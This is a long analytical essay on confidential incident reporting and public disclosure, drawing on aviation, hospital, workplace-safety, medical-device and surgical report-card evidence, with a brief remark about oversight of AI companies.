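In the United States, an airline can sign an agreement with its pilots' union and the FAA under the Aviation Safety Action Program. Pilots report their mistakes to their own company, which shares the reports with the union and the FAA, and the agreement limits punishment. This gives the airline fuller and faster information than NASA's published reports would. But any of the three parties can end the protection by refusing to take part (Levin, *Three airlines drop self-reporting safety program*, 2008).

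Four airlines' reporting programmes for pilots lapsed in this way. Delta's ended in 2006. Those at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008, when their two-year agreements came up for renewal, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009). American's programme had run for 14 years and was a model for other airlines. The pilots' union said that the company was using it to discipline captains for inadvertent mistakes, NBC DFW reported. The union wanted stronger wording, according to AVweb's *Voluntary Error Reporting Dropped*.

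According to the news report *Much-lauded American Airlines safety program likely ends next month*, American's managers replied that the programme worked well and offered to stop disciplining pilots for anything short of reckless behaviour. The terms were close to what the union wanted, so the disagreement seems to have been about whether pilots could trust the company to decide what counted as reckless. In *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008), the Flight Safety Foundation criticised both sides for letting the programme end during contract negotiations.

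American told pilots that they would lose the programme's protections on 13 October 2008 and promised a confidential hotline instead. A hotline can keep a pilot's name secret, but it does not by itself stop the company from punishing a pilot it identifies. Pilots could still report to NASA, but American would learn about its own problems only through NASA's alerts or from published reports that did not name the airline.

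American and its union restored the programme in March 2009, after more than five months without it. Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) called it the last big programme to return. Delta had agreed in January to bring back a revised version of its own programme, after more than two years without one. A law such as the EU regulation does not expire during a pay dispute, although it is harder to adapt to a particular airline.

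### Should companies get immunity too?

Most of these rules protect individuals rather than companies. The EU regulation defines a reporter as a natural person, so its ban on punishing reporters does not cover companies. It does protect companies indirectly, by forbidding governments to use occurrence reports to attribute blame or liability.

There is a good case for extending protection to companies as well as individuals. A pilot can report one bad landing, but only the airline can see that forty crews have had the same problem on the same runway, and only the airline can change the training. A company that expects to be fined over its staff's reports also has a reason to discourage them, even if the law protects the staff.

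Much of the reason for protecting individuals does not apply to companies. A controller may have seconds to make a decision and could lose a career over it, whereas a company has time to consider its choices and keeps the money it saves by cutting corners. It is also harder to tell whether a company's violation was inadvertent, because a mechanic may know about a problem that the directors do not. Immunity can weaken a company's incentive to prevent violations, particularly if it can protect itself by reporting every doubtful decision.

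Immunity also gives a company a reason to report only if it expects to be caught otherwise. Let *p* be the probability that the regulator would find out without a report, *F* the fine, and *R* the cost of reporting even with immunity, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. A company that considers only money will report when:

***R* < *p* × *F***

Suppose a company faces a $10 million fine for an incident, and reporting it would give the company immunity from the fine but cost $1 million in other ways. If the regulator has a 50% chance of finding out anyway, staying silent costs $5 million on average, so the company saves money by reporting. If the chance is 5%, silence costs only $500,000 on average, so reporting saves money only if concealment carries an additional penalty of more than $10 million. Without immunity, reporting would cost the company $11 million for certain, so it would have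 no financial reason to report unless concealment carried its own penalty.

Aviation regulators have radar, flight recorders and inspectors. In August 2026 Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, pointed out that authorities can see aircraft without a report, but that AI oversight lacks similar leverage when it relies on companies to volunteer evidence. He doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that pilots have.

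For decades, the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme has let an airline avoid a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA discovers it, stops the violation immediately and fixes the cause. These conditions were sensible, but they were not enforced in March 2007, when Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on dozens of Boeing 737s. The FAA supervisor responsible for enforcing them accepted the disclosure but let the airline fly the aircraft for days without inspecting them. Two FAA inspectors told Congress about this the following year, and the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

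## Does confidentiality bring in more reports?

Defenders of confidentiality and immunity usually rely on a prediction about behaviour. If the law protects pilots, controllers and nurses, they will report more, and the lessons from the extra reports will outweigh what the public loses. The EU's highest court accepted a version of this argument in the MH17 case, and Canada's Supreme Court dismissed another version as undocumented. The argument has four premises:

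1. People withhold reports because they fear the consequences.
2. Legal protection reduces the fear, so people report more.
3. More reports make operations safer.
4. Publishing the reports would undo the gain.

Confidentiality might double the number of reports without preventing any accidents. The argument for it is also hard to test because governments often introduce secrecy, immunity and a duty to report at the same time.

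### Are people silent because they are afraid?

Hospitals provide useful evidence because auditors there have compared reports with the harm that actually occurred. Opinion surveys suggest that fear discourages reporting. *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (Weissman, Annas and colleagues, 2005) describes a survey of chief executives and chief operating officers at randomly chosen hospitals in six US states, to which 203 of 320 hospitals responded. Most thought that a mandatory system without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting to the hospital's own internal system (69%) and encourage lawsuits (79%). 73% thought it would have no effect on patient safety or a negative one.

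These are executives' predictions about their staff, and the executives had their own reasons to dislike publicity. A survey of doctors described in *Physician Attitudes Toward Reporting Errors* comes closer to the views of the people who file reports. To improve reporting, 88% wanted the information kept confidential and out of lawsuits. But 85% wanted to hear how their hospital had used the reports, and only 27% had received any information from the staff who handle them. Doctors who never hear back may stop reporting even if confidentiality protects them.

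*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the US health department's inspector general, covers 293 cases in which medical care harmed patients at 189 hospitals. Reviewers found the cases in the medical records of 780 patients who were in hospital in October 2008 under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. They then asked the hospitals whether anyone had filed an incident report. Staff had reported 40 of the cases, or 14%, including only 2 of the 18 that led to death or permanent disability.

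Hospital administrators then gave a reason for each missing report:

| Outcome and administrators' explanation | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| Staff reported the event | 14% |
| Staff usually report this type of event but did not this time | 25% |
| Staff probably did not see the event as reportable | 62% |
| – no visible error caused it | 12% |
| – it was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
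| – it did little harm, or staff put the harm right | 11% |
| – it was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| – it happens often in hospitals | 8% |
| – symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
| – the patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| – no reason given | 2% |

Fear is not on the list of reasons, but administrators supplied that list, and a nurse who fears managers is unlikely to tell them so. For the 25%, administrators suspected that staff lacked time or assumed a colleague would report. Even if fear explained all of those cases, removing it would have raised the reporting rate from 14% to 38%, and hospitals would still have missed most of the harm.

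Fear could also account for part of the 62%, since staff who are afraid to report have a motive to call an infection a normal complication. But staff reported every patient fall in the sample and only 1 of 17 harmful events linked to catheters. A fall can embarrass a ward at least as much as an infection, so recognition explains the difference better than fear does. Staff know that a fall is an incident, and hospitals train them to report it.

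The HHS Office of Inspector General found in *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* that about 12% of harmful events met a state's reporting requirements, but hospitals reported only 1%. Most of the unreported events were also missing from the hospitals' own reporting systems, which suggests that hospitals had failed to identify them rather than chosen to conceal them.

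The office repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025. Hospitals had captured 35% of 266 harmful events and missed 49%, and the auditors could not classify the rest, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The increase from 14% to 35% overstates the improvement, because the new figure includes harm that hospitals found by reviewing records or monitoring patients, as well as harm that staff reported. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. They said that hospitals should have captured only 8% of the missed events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

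One of the newer findings, in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, concerns 94 events that hospitals had already recorded. The rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to Medicare's administrators or to their state, but they reported only 5. Failure to notice the events can't explain this. Hospitals may have feared the regulators or misunderstood the rules, but 15 events are too few to settle which.

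Fear probably matters more in aviation. A controller who lets two aircraft get closer than the required distance has usually broken a numerical rule, so it is harder to argue that nothing reportable happened. According to FlightGlobal, police prosecuted three Dutch controllers in 2000 over a runway incursion at Schiphol, and the Dutch air traffic control agency linked the case to a drop in controllers' reporting. In a separate FlightGlobal article, a Eurocontrol official gave his own estimate that controllers across Europe probably failed to report more than ten incidents for each one they reported.

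Fear can also produce reports, but poor ones. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) draws on two years spent with an organisation of 1,400 people that was replacing a punitive system. Before the change, employees reported their own errors to their line managers because they expected someone else to do so if they didn't. A quick confession also ended the inquiry. One employee said, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place", and that the manager had encouraged this. The reports blamed human error, and the organisation learned very little from them.

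### The Danish reform

Denmark is the standard example of protection increasing reports, but reporting there first fell when reports lost their secrecy. In 1997 the freedom of information act forced the Danish aviation regulator to reveal the contents of pilots' and airlines' occurrence reports. Operators complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the regulator additional information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (2007), which Henning Christensen, a director at the regulator, wrote for an ICAO meeting.

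Air traffic controllers feared sanctions, so they were not reporting cases in which aircraft came too close to each other. In 2000 the chairman of their association went on national television and described the obstacles to reporting, and a parliamentary committee asked the association to explain. Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001.

Under Denmark's new system, pilots, controllers, aircraft mechanics and airports must report incidents or risk a fine. People who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The reports are exempt from the freedom of information act, and breaching their confidentiality is an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024).

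In the first year of protected reporting, controllers' reports to Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, rose from 15 to 980. This 65-fold increase, which advocates often quote, overstates the effect. A guide to just culture by GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation safety group, also gives figures for losses of separation, when aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Reports of these roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. The earlier reports therefore all appear to have been losses of separation, while most of the 980 covered smaller deviations and technical faults that controllers had not previously reported.

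Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a conference paper presented by Denmark. The paper doesn't give the earlier counts, so it is unclear how much of this increase was recovery from an earlier fall. Reporting has to double to make up for a 50% fall, so if pilots were still reporting at the 1998 rate just before the reform, a 75% rise would have left them below the 1996 level.

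At the same time, regulators issued lists of reportable events, and Naviair introduced electronic forms, briefed its controllers and set up a six-person investigation department, which replied to each reporter. Controllers also had a new reason to report first, because if a pilot reported a controller's mistake, the controller was protected only by reporting it too. Confidentiality, immunity, easier forms and the threat of a fine could each have contributed, but the Danish figures don't show how much each one did.

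The duty to report could have had a large effect on its own. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, by Georgetown University researchers Dixon and Frase (2024), compares two systems covering hospitals in New York State. A mandatory state system recorded 11,028 events from 1998 to 2003, while a voluntary national one collected 176 from the state over a similar period. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the voluntary system asked only for "sentinel events", a category of especially serious cases. Still, that difference is unlikely to explain all of a 60-fold gap.

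Voluntary schemes offer a way to study protection without a legal duty to report. In 2007, the US Federal Railroad Administration began a confidential programme in which staff at participating railways could report close calls to a neutral outside body without being disciplined. Workers used it, but the railways had no comparable earlier count of close calls, so the number of reports cannot show whether reporting increased. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, US air traffic controllers' share of the reports that NASA received rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, when NASA was also receiving reports through a new protected programme for controllers. That programme gave controllers a convenient new way to report as well as protection, so the rise can't be attributed to protection alone.

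Dekker and Laursen asked employees why they had become more willing to report. In the organisation they studied, staff could now bypass their managers and speak in confidence to a safety team made up of fellow operators. Reports increased and became more detailed. Employees said the main reason was the feeling that they could "make a difference", rather than the end of punishment. The evidence is limited to interviews in one unnamed organisation, the article gives no number of reports, and the researchers worked closely with the team they were assessing. But the finding matches what the surveyed doctors said about feedback, and a confidentiality rule might achieve much less than the Danish rule without someone competent to read the reports.

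Confidentiality protections also fail to encourage reporting if people don't trust them. In 2005 Congress let US hospitals share safety data in confidence with specialist bodies called patient safety organisations. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2025) found that some hospitals were still reluctant to share, partly because they were unsure how far the legal protections went.

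### Why the number of reports doesn't measure safety

Even a real increase in reports says little about safety by itself. The number of reports depends on three things:

**reports = events × share noticed × share reported**

The last factor is the share of noticed events that someone goes on to report. These invented figures show how the factors combine:

| Invented case | Events | Share noticed | Share reported | Reports |
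|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 100 | 50% | 40% | 20 |
| Safer operations and more willing staff | 50 | 50% | 80% | 20 |
| More willing staff only | 100 | 50% | 80% | 40 |
| Better detection only | 100 | 100% | 40% | 40 |
| More dangerous operations only | 200 | 50% | 40% | 40 |

In the starting year, staff report 20% of 100 events. In the safer year, they report 40% of 50 events. Both years produce 20 reports, so the count alone doesn't show that the number of dangerous events has halved. The three cases with 40 reports are equally hard to tell apart by count, even though in one of them the operation has become twice as dangerous.

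The number of reports can rise because staff report more of what goes wrong or because more goes wrong. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators interviewed for the inspector general's 2012 audit raised this problem about their own data. GAIN Working Group E's claim that any increase in reporting "should be seen as a healthy safety indicator" is therefore wrong as a statistical rule. Managers are still sensible to tell staff this, because a manager who treats each report as a failure will receive fewer of them.

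Analysts need a second source to separate the factors. The hospital auditors used medical records to count events independently. Near Reagan National Airport, the roughly 18 close calls reported each year were about 27% of the 67 that radar detected. The two counts cover only roughly the same kind of event, so 27% is a rough estimate of the share of events noticed multiplied by the share of noticed events reported.

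Comparing reports from two groups can also give an estimate of the total number of events. Suppose pilots report 50 losses of separation in a year, controllers report 40, and 20 events appear in both sets. Controllers reported 20 of the 50 events known from pilots, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all events, the true total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The method assumes that controllers are equally likely to report an event whether or not a pilot reports it. In practice, both groups are more likely to report frightening events, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Denmark requires both groups to report, so it could make this calculation.

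### Do more reports prevent accidents?

A report improves safety only if someone investigates it, finds a cause and changes something. In the 2008 hospital sample, 28 of the 40 reported events led to an investigation and 5 to a change in policy or practice. Of the 48 captured events that the later audit had enough information to follow, hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. Doubling the number of reports would do little for patients if hospitals handled the extra ones in the same way, though more reports of the same problem may make a pattern easier to spot.

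Denmark is a more encouraging case. Early reports showed many risks of runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Analysis traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. In autumn 2002, the regulator ran a campaign for pilots, flying clubs, training schools and others. According to Christensen, there were 23 incursions involving private aircraft in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006.

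The rise in 2003 probably reflects the campaign, which would have made people notice and report more incursions. The later fall more likely reflects a real improvement. The whole system averaged about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007, against 3,617 in 2002, so there is no sign that people were becoming less willing to report in general. Incursions could also have fallen because there was less training at that airport, and Christensen gives no traffic figures. But the regulator did act on a specific hazard identified through reports, which is how reporting should work according to the argument.

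Dixon and Frase credit New York's mandatory system with a similar success. The state used its data to write new rules in 2001 against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, and such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. This evidence is weak because two yearly counts of this size would differ by eight or more over a quarter of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. Both years also came after the rules, so the comparison does not show what happened when they took effect.

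Evaluators of the US railway programme looked at accidents as well as reports. An interim evaluation at one Union Pacific site found that the railway was moving about 30% more cars between incidents than before. This is a better measure than a count of reports because it accounts for traffic and does not depend on workers' willingness to report close calls. But the result comes from a single site whose managers and unions had volunteered. The programme also brought them together to fix problems found through the reports, and that cooperation might have reduced incidents even without confidentiality.

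Aviation accidents are too rare in a small country to show whether a reporting system reduces them. Danish airspace handled about 550,000 flights under instrument rules each year in the early 2000s. At the 2025 worldwide rate of one accident for about every 760,000 flights, that much traffic would produce roughly seven accidents in ten years. If a reporting system halved the risk, the number would fall to between three and four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dekker and Laursen cite a review of 58 studies of safety programmes in several industries, which concluded that other influences made the programmes' effects on organisational learning almost impossible to demonstrate.

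The lack of proof is therefore weak evidence against reporting. Supporters have a stronger case when they cite specific hazards that were fixed after someone reported them, such as the closed-runway marking that Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint after a NASA alert. These cases show that reports can be useful, but not how many more reports would justify a given loss of public information.

### What happened when reports became public

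The fall in Danish reporting after 1997 is the strongest evidence that publicity discourages reports. The timing fits, and the investigation board's reaction shows that institutions became more guarded, as individuals did. However, the figure comes from the regulator, which had campaigned for the new law, and Christensen does not say whether anything else changed. Before 2001, Danish reporters had no protection from prosecution. A newspaper could obtain a pilot's account of a mistake and a prosecutor could act on it, so the fall may show how people respond to losing secrecy when they have no immunity.

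Weissman's survey asked hospital leaders in six states with different rules (listed by HealthDay) what they would do. In Massachusetts and Colorado, which let the public see some reported information, 22% said they were willing to release their hospital's name. In the other four states, which had confidential systems or no mandatory ones, 4% to 6% were. This could mean that hospitals become more accepting of disclosure, or that states pass disclosure laws where hospitals object less. However, leaders in states with confidential systems said they were more likely to report certain incidents, according to *Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals*. Neither result shows how many incidents hospitals reported.

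The clearest test of whether publicity reduces reporting came from the United States in 2009, when the FAA released its database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. That January, a US Airways jet struck a flock of geese, lost power in both engines and ditched in the Hudson River, and news organisations asked for the data. In March the FAA proposed to keep the data secret. Reporting was voluntary, and the agency argued that airports and airlines would report less if the public could use the raw numbers to compare them unfairly. The NTSB objected. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, overruled the FAA, which put the database online in April.

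Wildlife strike reports to the FAA rose from about 7,600 for 2008 to about 9,500 for 2009, although airlines flew less during the recession. Richard Dolbeer, a wildlife biologist who studied the data for the FAA, estimated that people reported about 20% of strikes at larger US airports in the early 1990s, around 40% from 2004 to 2008, and 47% from 2009 to 2013.

Reporting rose after publication, contrary to the FAA's prediction, but publication did not necessarily cause the increase. The share of strikes reported was already rising before 2009, and the Hudson ditching, which millions saw on television, gave pilots and airports another reason to report bird strikes. Reporting might have risen even faster without the release, but in that case the deterrent effect was small enough for these other influences to outweigh it.

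The Danish and American releases also exposed different people to different risks. A Danish pilot's report could describe the pilot's own error. A bird strike is rarely anyone's fault, and the FAA removed reporters' names from the public database but left in the names of airports and airlines. The bird-strike case is therefore good evidence that companies will keep reporting under their own names when the events are largely blameless. It is much weaker evidence that they would keep reporting their own negligence, since publication could lead to lawsuits or drive away customers.

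Since the 2001 reform, Denmark has kept individual reports secret, while the regulator has published an anonymised annual report on what they show. The annual report was mainly statistical until 2003, and from 2004 it also included analysis and an account of the regulator's response. The average of 3,700 reports a year includes three years of this fuller publication, and Christensen's figures show no sign that it discouraged reporting.

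## What the public gains from disclosure and loses from secrecy

Denmark's regulator publishes the lessons of several thousand incident reports a year and keeps the reports secret, so the public has to trust that it has drawn the right lessons. People who want authorities to publish more usually rely on four claims:

1. People exposed to a risk have a claim to know about it.
2. Publicity deters carelessness.
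3. Outsiders find patterns that regulators miss.
4. Secrecy can protect the regulator as well as the person who reports.

The first claim is moral and would hold even if publication prevented no accidents. It doesn't cover everything in a report. A passenger has a stake in knowing whether an airline's crews keep descending too early, but much less of a stake in knowing which captain did so. The other three claims are about the effects of disclosure, so evidence can support or weaken them.

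### Publicising employers who break safety rules

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, told all its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, and to send it to local newspapers and trade magazines. David Michaels, who ran the agency, called this "regulation by shaming". *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses the fine threshold to measure the effect of the publicity.

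OSHA publicised the worst offenders, so comparing publicised workplaces with all others would mislead. But a workplace fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, except that it is more likely to appear in the local paper. OSHA told only its own staff about the cut-off for publicity, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine just below it. Johnson counted the violations that inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km, whose managers were likely to have seen the story.

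Regional offices applied the rule loosely, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. In the 2017 working paper, Johnson corrects for this with a division:

**effect of one press release = difference in violations at the cut-off ÷ difference in the chance of a release**

Inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per visit near workplaces fined just above the cut-off than near those fined just below it. Dividing by 0.26, the increase in press releases at the cut-off, gives about 1.7 fewer violations per visit for each press release. That is a 73% reduction from the comparison group's average of 2.36. The effect lasted all three years. Johnson found no effect at made-up cut-offs or among nearby workplaces in other sectors.

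The working paper also reports fewer serious accidents, meaning those that killed a worker or put at least three in hospital. Areas around workplaces fined just above the cut-off had 0.13 fewer over three years, 47% below the comparison group. The same division gives 0.5 fewer accidents per press release, which is hard to take literally because the comparison group averaged only about 0.28. Publicity may well have reduced accidents, but chance probably inflated the estimate.

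Johnson's best-known result is that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) explains the calculation. In the three years after a release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 31 miles, and they find about 30% fewer violations. An ordinary inspection cuts later violations at the inspected site by 48%. Multiplying 311 by 0.30 and dividing by 0.48 gives 194, close to the published 210. The working paper counted only workplaces within 5 km and got 40. The figure therefore depends on how far the effect spreads, though even the equivalent of 40 inspections would justify a press release.

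Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that publicity worked only where unions were strong. Johnson infers that employers were worried about what their workers would do with the news. If so, publishing safety information may achieve little where its readers have no leverage.

None of this shows what would happen if regulators publicised incidents that companies had reported themselves. OSHA's inspectors found the violations, so employers couldn't keep them out of the news by not reporting them. Companies that report their own incidents could respond to publicity by reporting less, so the study supports publicising what a regulator discovers much more strongly than publicising what a company volunteers. The accident figures are also vulnerable to underreporting, because OSHA learns of most serious accidents from employers, although deaths are hard to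 hide.

OSHA also issued the press releases before employers could appeal. Some stayed online after the citation had been reversed, and employers' lawyers complained on JD Supra that the publicity made their clients less willing to settle. In September 2020 the Labor Department told OSHA to stop publicising most penalties "before achieving a successful outcome", according to Safety+Health's *DOL guidance memo instructs OSHA to halt news releases about employer penalties*. The department now publicises some proposed penalties again, such as the $264,380 in fines it announced against the truck parts distributor FleetPride in July 2026, while the company could still contest them (US Department of Labor, 2026).

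### The device reports that few people knew about

For almost twenty years, the FDA let the makers of about 100 medical devices keep many injuries and malfunctions out of MAUDE, its public database of device problems, and send summaries to a separate database instead. According to MassDevice, the reason was that these problems were "well-known and well-documented with the FDA". Robert Califf, a former head of the agency, said he had never heard of the programme.

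In March 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* exposed an FDA database of device incidents that was hidden from the public. At least 1.1 million incidents had gone into it since 2016, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Hidden FDA reports detail harm caused by scores of medical devices* (2019). KFF Health News found that in 2016 alone, Covidien, which makes surgical staplers, reported 84 injuries or malfunctions to MAUDE, the FDA's public database, and nearly 10,000 to the hidden one. A surgeon who checked the public database would have seen fewer than 1% of these reports.

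Scott Gottlieb, who then ran the FDA, said at first that he had no immediate plans to release the reports. In June the agency published 5.7 million of them and ended the programme. It had begun reviewing stapler safety soon after the story ran. In October 2021 it reclassified the devices to tighten oversight and sent doctors new guidance on using them. Patients have since used the released records in lawsuits.

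This is strong evidence for the third and fourth claims. The FDA had held the stapler reports for years but started its review only after journalists described them. The raw counts don't show how often staplers fail, because surgeons use them in very large numbers, but they were enough to justify a review. The secrecy also had little benefit, because manufacturers had to report these events anyway. The programme saved paperwork rather than encouraging people to share information they were afraid to give. Surgeons may also be unaware of a device problem that is well known to the regulator.

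### NASA's withheld pilot survey

NASA's refusal to release its survey of pilots makes a weaker case for outside analysis. Between April 2001 and December 2004, its contractor interviewed about 25,000 airline pilots and 5,000 private and other non-airline pilots by telephone, asking how often they had encountered particular hazards. The survey was meant to measure rates and trends, which NASA's voluntary reports cannot do. It cost $11.23 million, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008). NASA published no analysis of the answers.

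The Associated Press requested data from a NASA survey of pilots under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2007 NASA refused, partly because release could affect "public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of," the airlines. That reasoning would justify withholding any bad safety news. The news agency's sources said the survey had found twice as many bird strikes, runway incursions and near misses as official records showed, FlightGlobal reported. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, disowned the wording before a congressional committee and promised to release the data. According to SpaceNews, he told reporters that the law still required NASA to protect the pilots' identities and companies' confidential information.

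NASA posted a redacted version on 31 December 2007. Bart Gordon, who chaired the committee, complained that NASA had removed too much and had used a format that was hard to analyse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA releases partial results of pilot survey*. A fuller release in September 2008 split each pilot's answers into separate files by type of event, with the pilots in a different random order in each file. This made pilots harder to identify, but it prevented analysts from spotting a pilot whose answers were all implausible. Both releases gave only the year of each interview, so nobody could check for seasonal patterns or see whether a new procedure had worked.

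In the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), a committee of outside experts found that many pilots had given implausibly large numbers in the survey, and that the sample included too many pilots of wide-body jets. The committee advised against using the released data to estimate rates or trends. The alarming figures that had made the refusal look like a cover-up were therefore unreliable.

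Release still did some good. NASA's own working groups had failed to validate the data or agree on what to publish, but the dispute led to the first thorough account of what the project had got wrong. The committee also thought NASA should have planned for release from the start. Before the survey began, the project's managers assured an advisory group that freedom-of-information requests would pose no risk to pilots' confidentiality. When a request came, NASA had to improvise its redactions. To calculate rates, outsiders needed total flying hours, which NASA could have published for more groups of pilots without identifying anyone.

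### New York's surgeons and the patients they turned away

Publicity can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. New York State began reporting on deaths after heart bypass surgery in 1989, adjusting the rates for how ill each surgeon's patients were. In 1990, officials gave The New York Times the first results with numbers in place of the hospitals' names, and the names came out the next day. A freedom-of-information lawsuit later made individual surgeons' rates public, according to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group.

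Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) report in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* that New York's adjusted death rate for bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Surgeons can improve their published rates by operating better or by turning away patients who are likely to die. In one survey, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta, a condition for which the state published no results. Robeznieks (2005) reported that almost 80% of the heart specialists who answered a later survey agreed that the publication of results had influenced their decisions about unblocking arteries in high-risk patients. A state health official replied that the answers more likely reflected ordinary medical judgement about excessive risk, according to HealthDay's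 *Some Doctors Avoid Heart Procedure for Risky Patients*.

If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate after surgery can fall while more people die. The invented figures below are for 1,000 patients who all need an operation:

| | Surgeons accept everyone | Surgeons refuse 50 high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients operated on (2% die) | 900, of whom 18 die | 900, of whom 18 die |
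| High-risk patients operated on (20% die) | 100, of whom 20 die | 50, of whom 10 die |
| High-risk patients refused (30% die) | 0 | 50, of whom 15 die |
| Death rate after surgery | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Total deaths | 38 | 43 |

Perfect risk adjustment would remove a surgeon's incentive to refuse sicker patients, because surgeons with healthier patients would have to meet a stricter standard. But no adjustment captures everything about a patient, and a surgeon who doubts the formula still has a reason to refuse sicker ones.

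A fair test therefore has to include people who never had the operation. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) did this with national Medicare data. They found that publication in New York and Pennsylvania improved the matching of patients to hospitals but also led doctors to select patients. On balance, at least in the short run, treatment cost more and health outcomes were worse, particularly for sicker patients. According to a later review, *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, the evidence that average mortality rose was statistically marginal.

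Other research points the other way. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* describes a study in which elderly New Yorkers with heart attacks became more likely to have bypass surgery after publication began, and the share of residents who left the state for the operation fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. Deaths after bypass among Medicare patients fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally, though this comparison leaves out patients whom surgeons refused. Both sets of findings could be true if surgeons operated on more patients overall but, as Dranove and colleagues found, shifted some of the sickest to less effective treatments that the state did not report on.

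Patients made little use of New York's report cards on bypass surgery. Jha and Epstein (2006), in *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system*, found that patients who chose a top-performing hospital or surgeon were about half as likely to die as those who chose from the bottom quarter. Yet good results did not bring hospitals or surgeons a larger share of patients. Surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely to retire or leave practice, so publication seems to have worked mainly through its effect on surgeons. It is harder to say whether it drove out the worst surgeons or the unluckiest.

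Luck has a large effect on a single surgeon's death rate in any one year. If a surgeon performs 50 operations a year and the normal death rate is 2%, a surgeon with a 4% rate would still have one death or none in 40% of years. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) examined this problem for British surgeons. New York reduces it by publishing surgeons' figures over three-year periods.

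States can also limit the incentive to refuse patients. Surgeons and cardiologists became less cautious after some authorities stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood, according to Leivaditis and colleagues. In all these cases doctors could not hide the deaths, so publicity distorted their choice of patients. People who decide whether to file a report that could embarrass them have an easier option, which is not to file it.

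### What the victims' families ask for

Relatives of people killed in accidents have the strongest claim to know what happened. In 2025 their federation, ACVFFI, asked ICAO's assembly to press countries to publish full preliminary and final reports on time, and asked that ICAO's safety audits check that they do. It also wanted ICAO to state clearly that a preliminary report does not replace a final one, since preliminary reports do not analyse the systemic failures that may have led to an accident. Part of its argument is that without a report, other airlines do not learn of a hazard that might kill again.

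These requests don't conflict with the protections for witnesses and pilots, because the federation asked for reports that Annex 13 already expects, not for cockpit recordings, witness statements or names. In a joint paper that February, groups representing airlines, pilots, controllers, airports and manufacturers had raised the same concern about missing reports.

Investigators reply that conclusions must wait for a full investigation, as India's investigators did on the first anniversary of the Air India crash. That is a good reason to withhold a cause, but it doesn't justify saying almost nothing about progress. Without prejudging the cause, investigators could list which tests remain, who is doing them and when they expect results. The reply also doesn't help families in countries that never publish a final report, which may lack the staff, money or political will to do so.

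### Four ways to combine disclosure and protection

Existing schemes are rarely completely secret or completely open. NASA's aviation newsletter and Denmark's annual report publish lessons drawn from private reports. This protects individuals well, and readers can learn from an error without knowing who made it. However, outsiders cannot check whether the analysts overlooked something, as the FDA appears to have done with staplers.

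Another approach is to name the company and leave out its staff. The Labor Department's announcement about FleetPride named the company but not the worker who suffocated while inspecting a tanker trailer. Surgeons seem to find this approach fairer. *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons’ Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* reports that, of 44 trainees who responded to a survey, 89% favoured publishing hospitals' death rates and 23% favoured publishing individual surgeons'. The response rate was only 17%, and trainees have an obvious personal stake in the issue.

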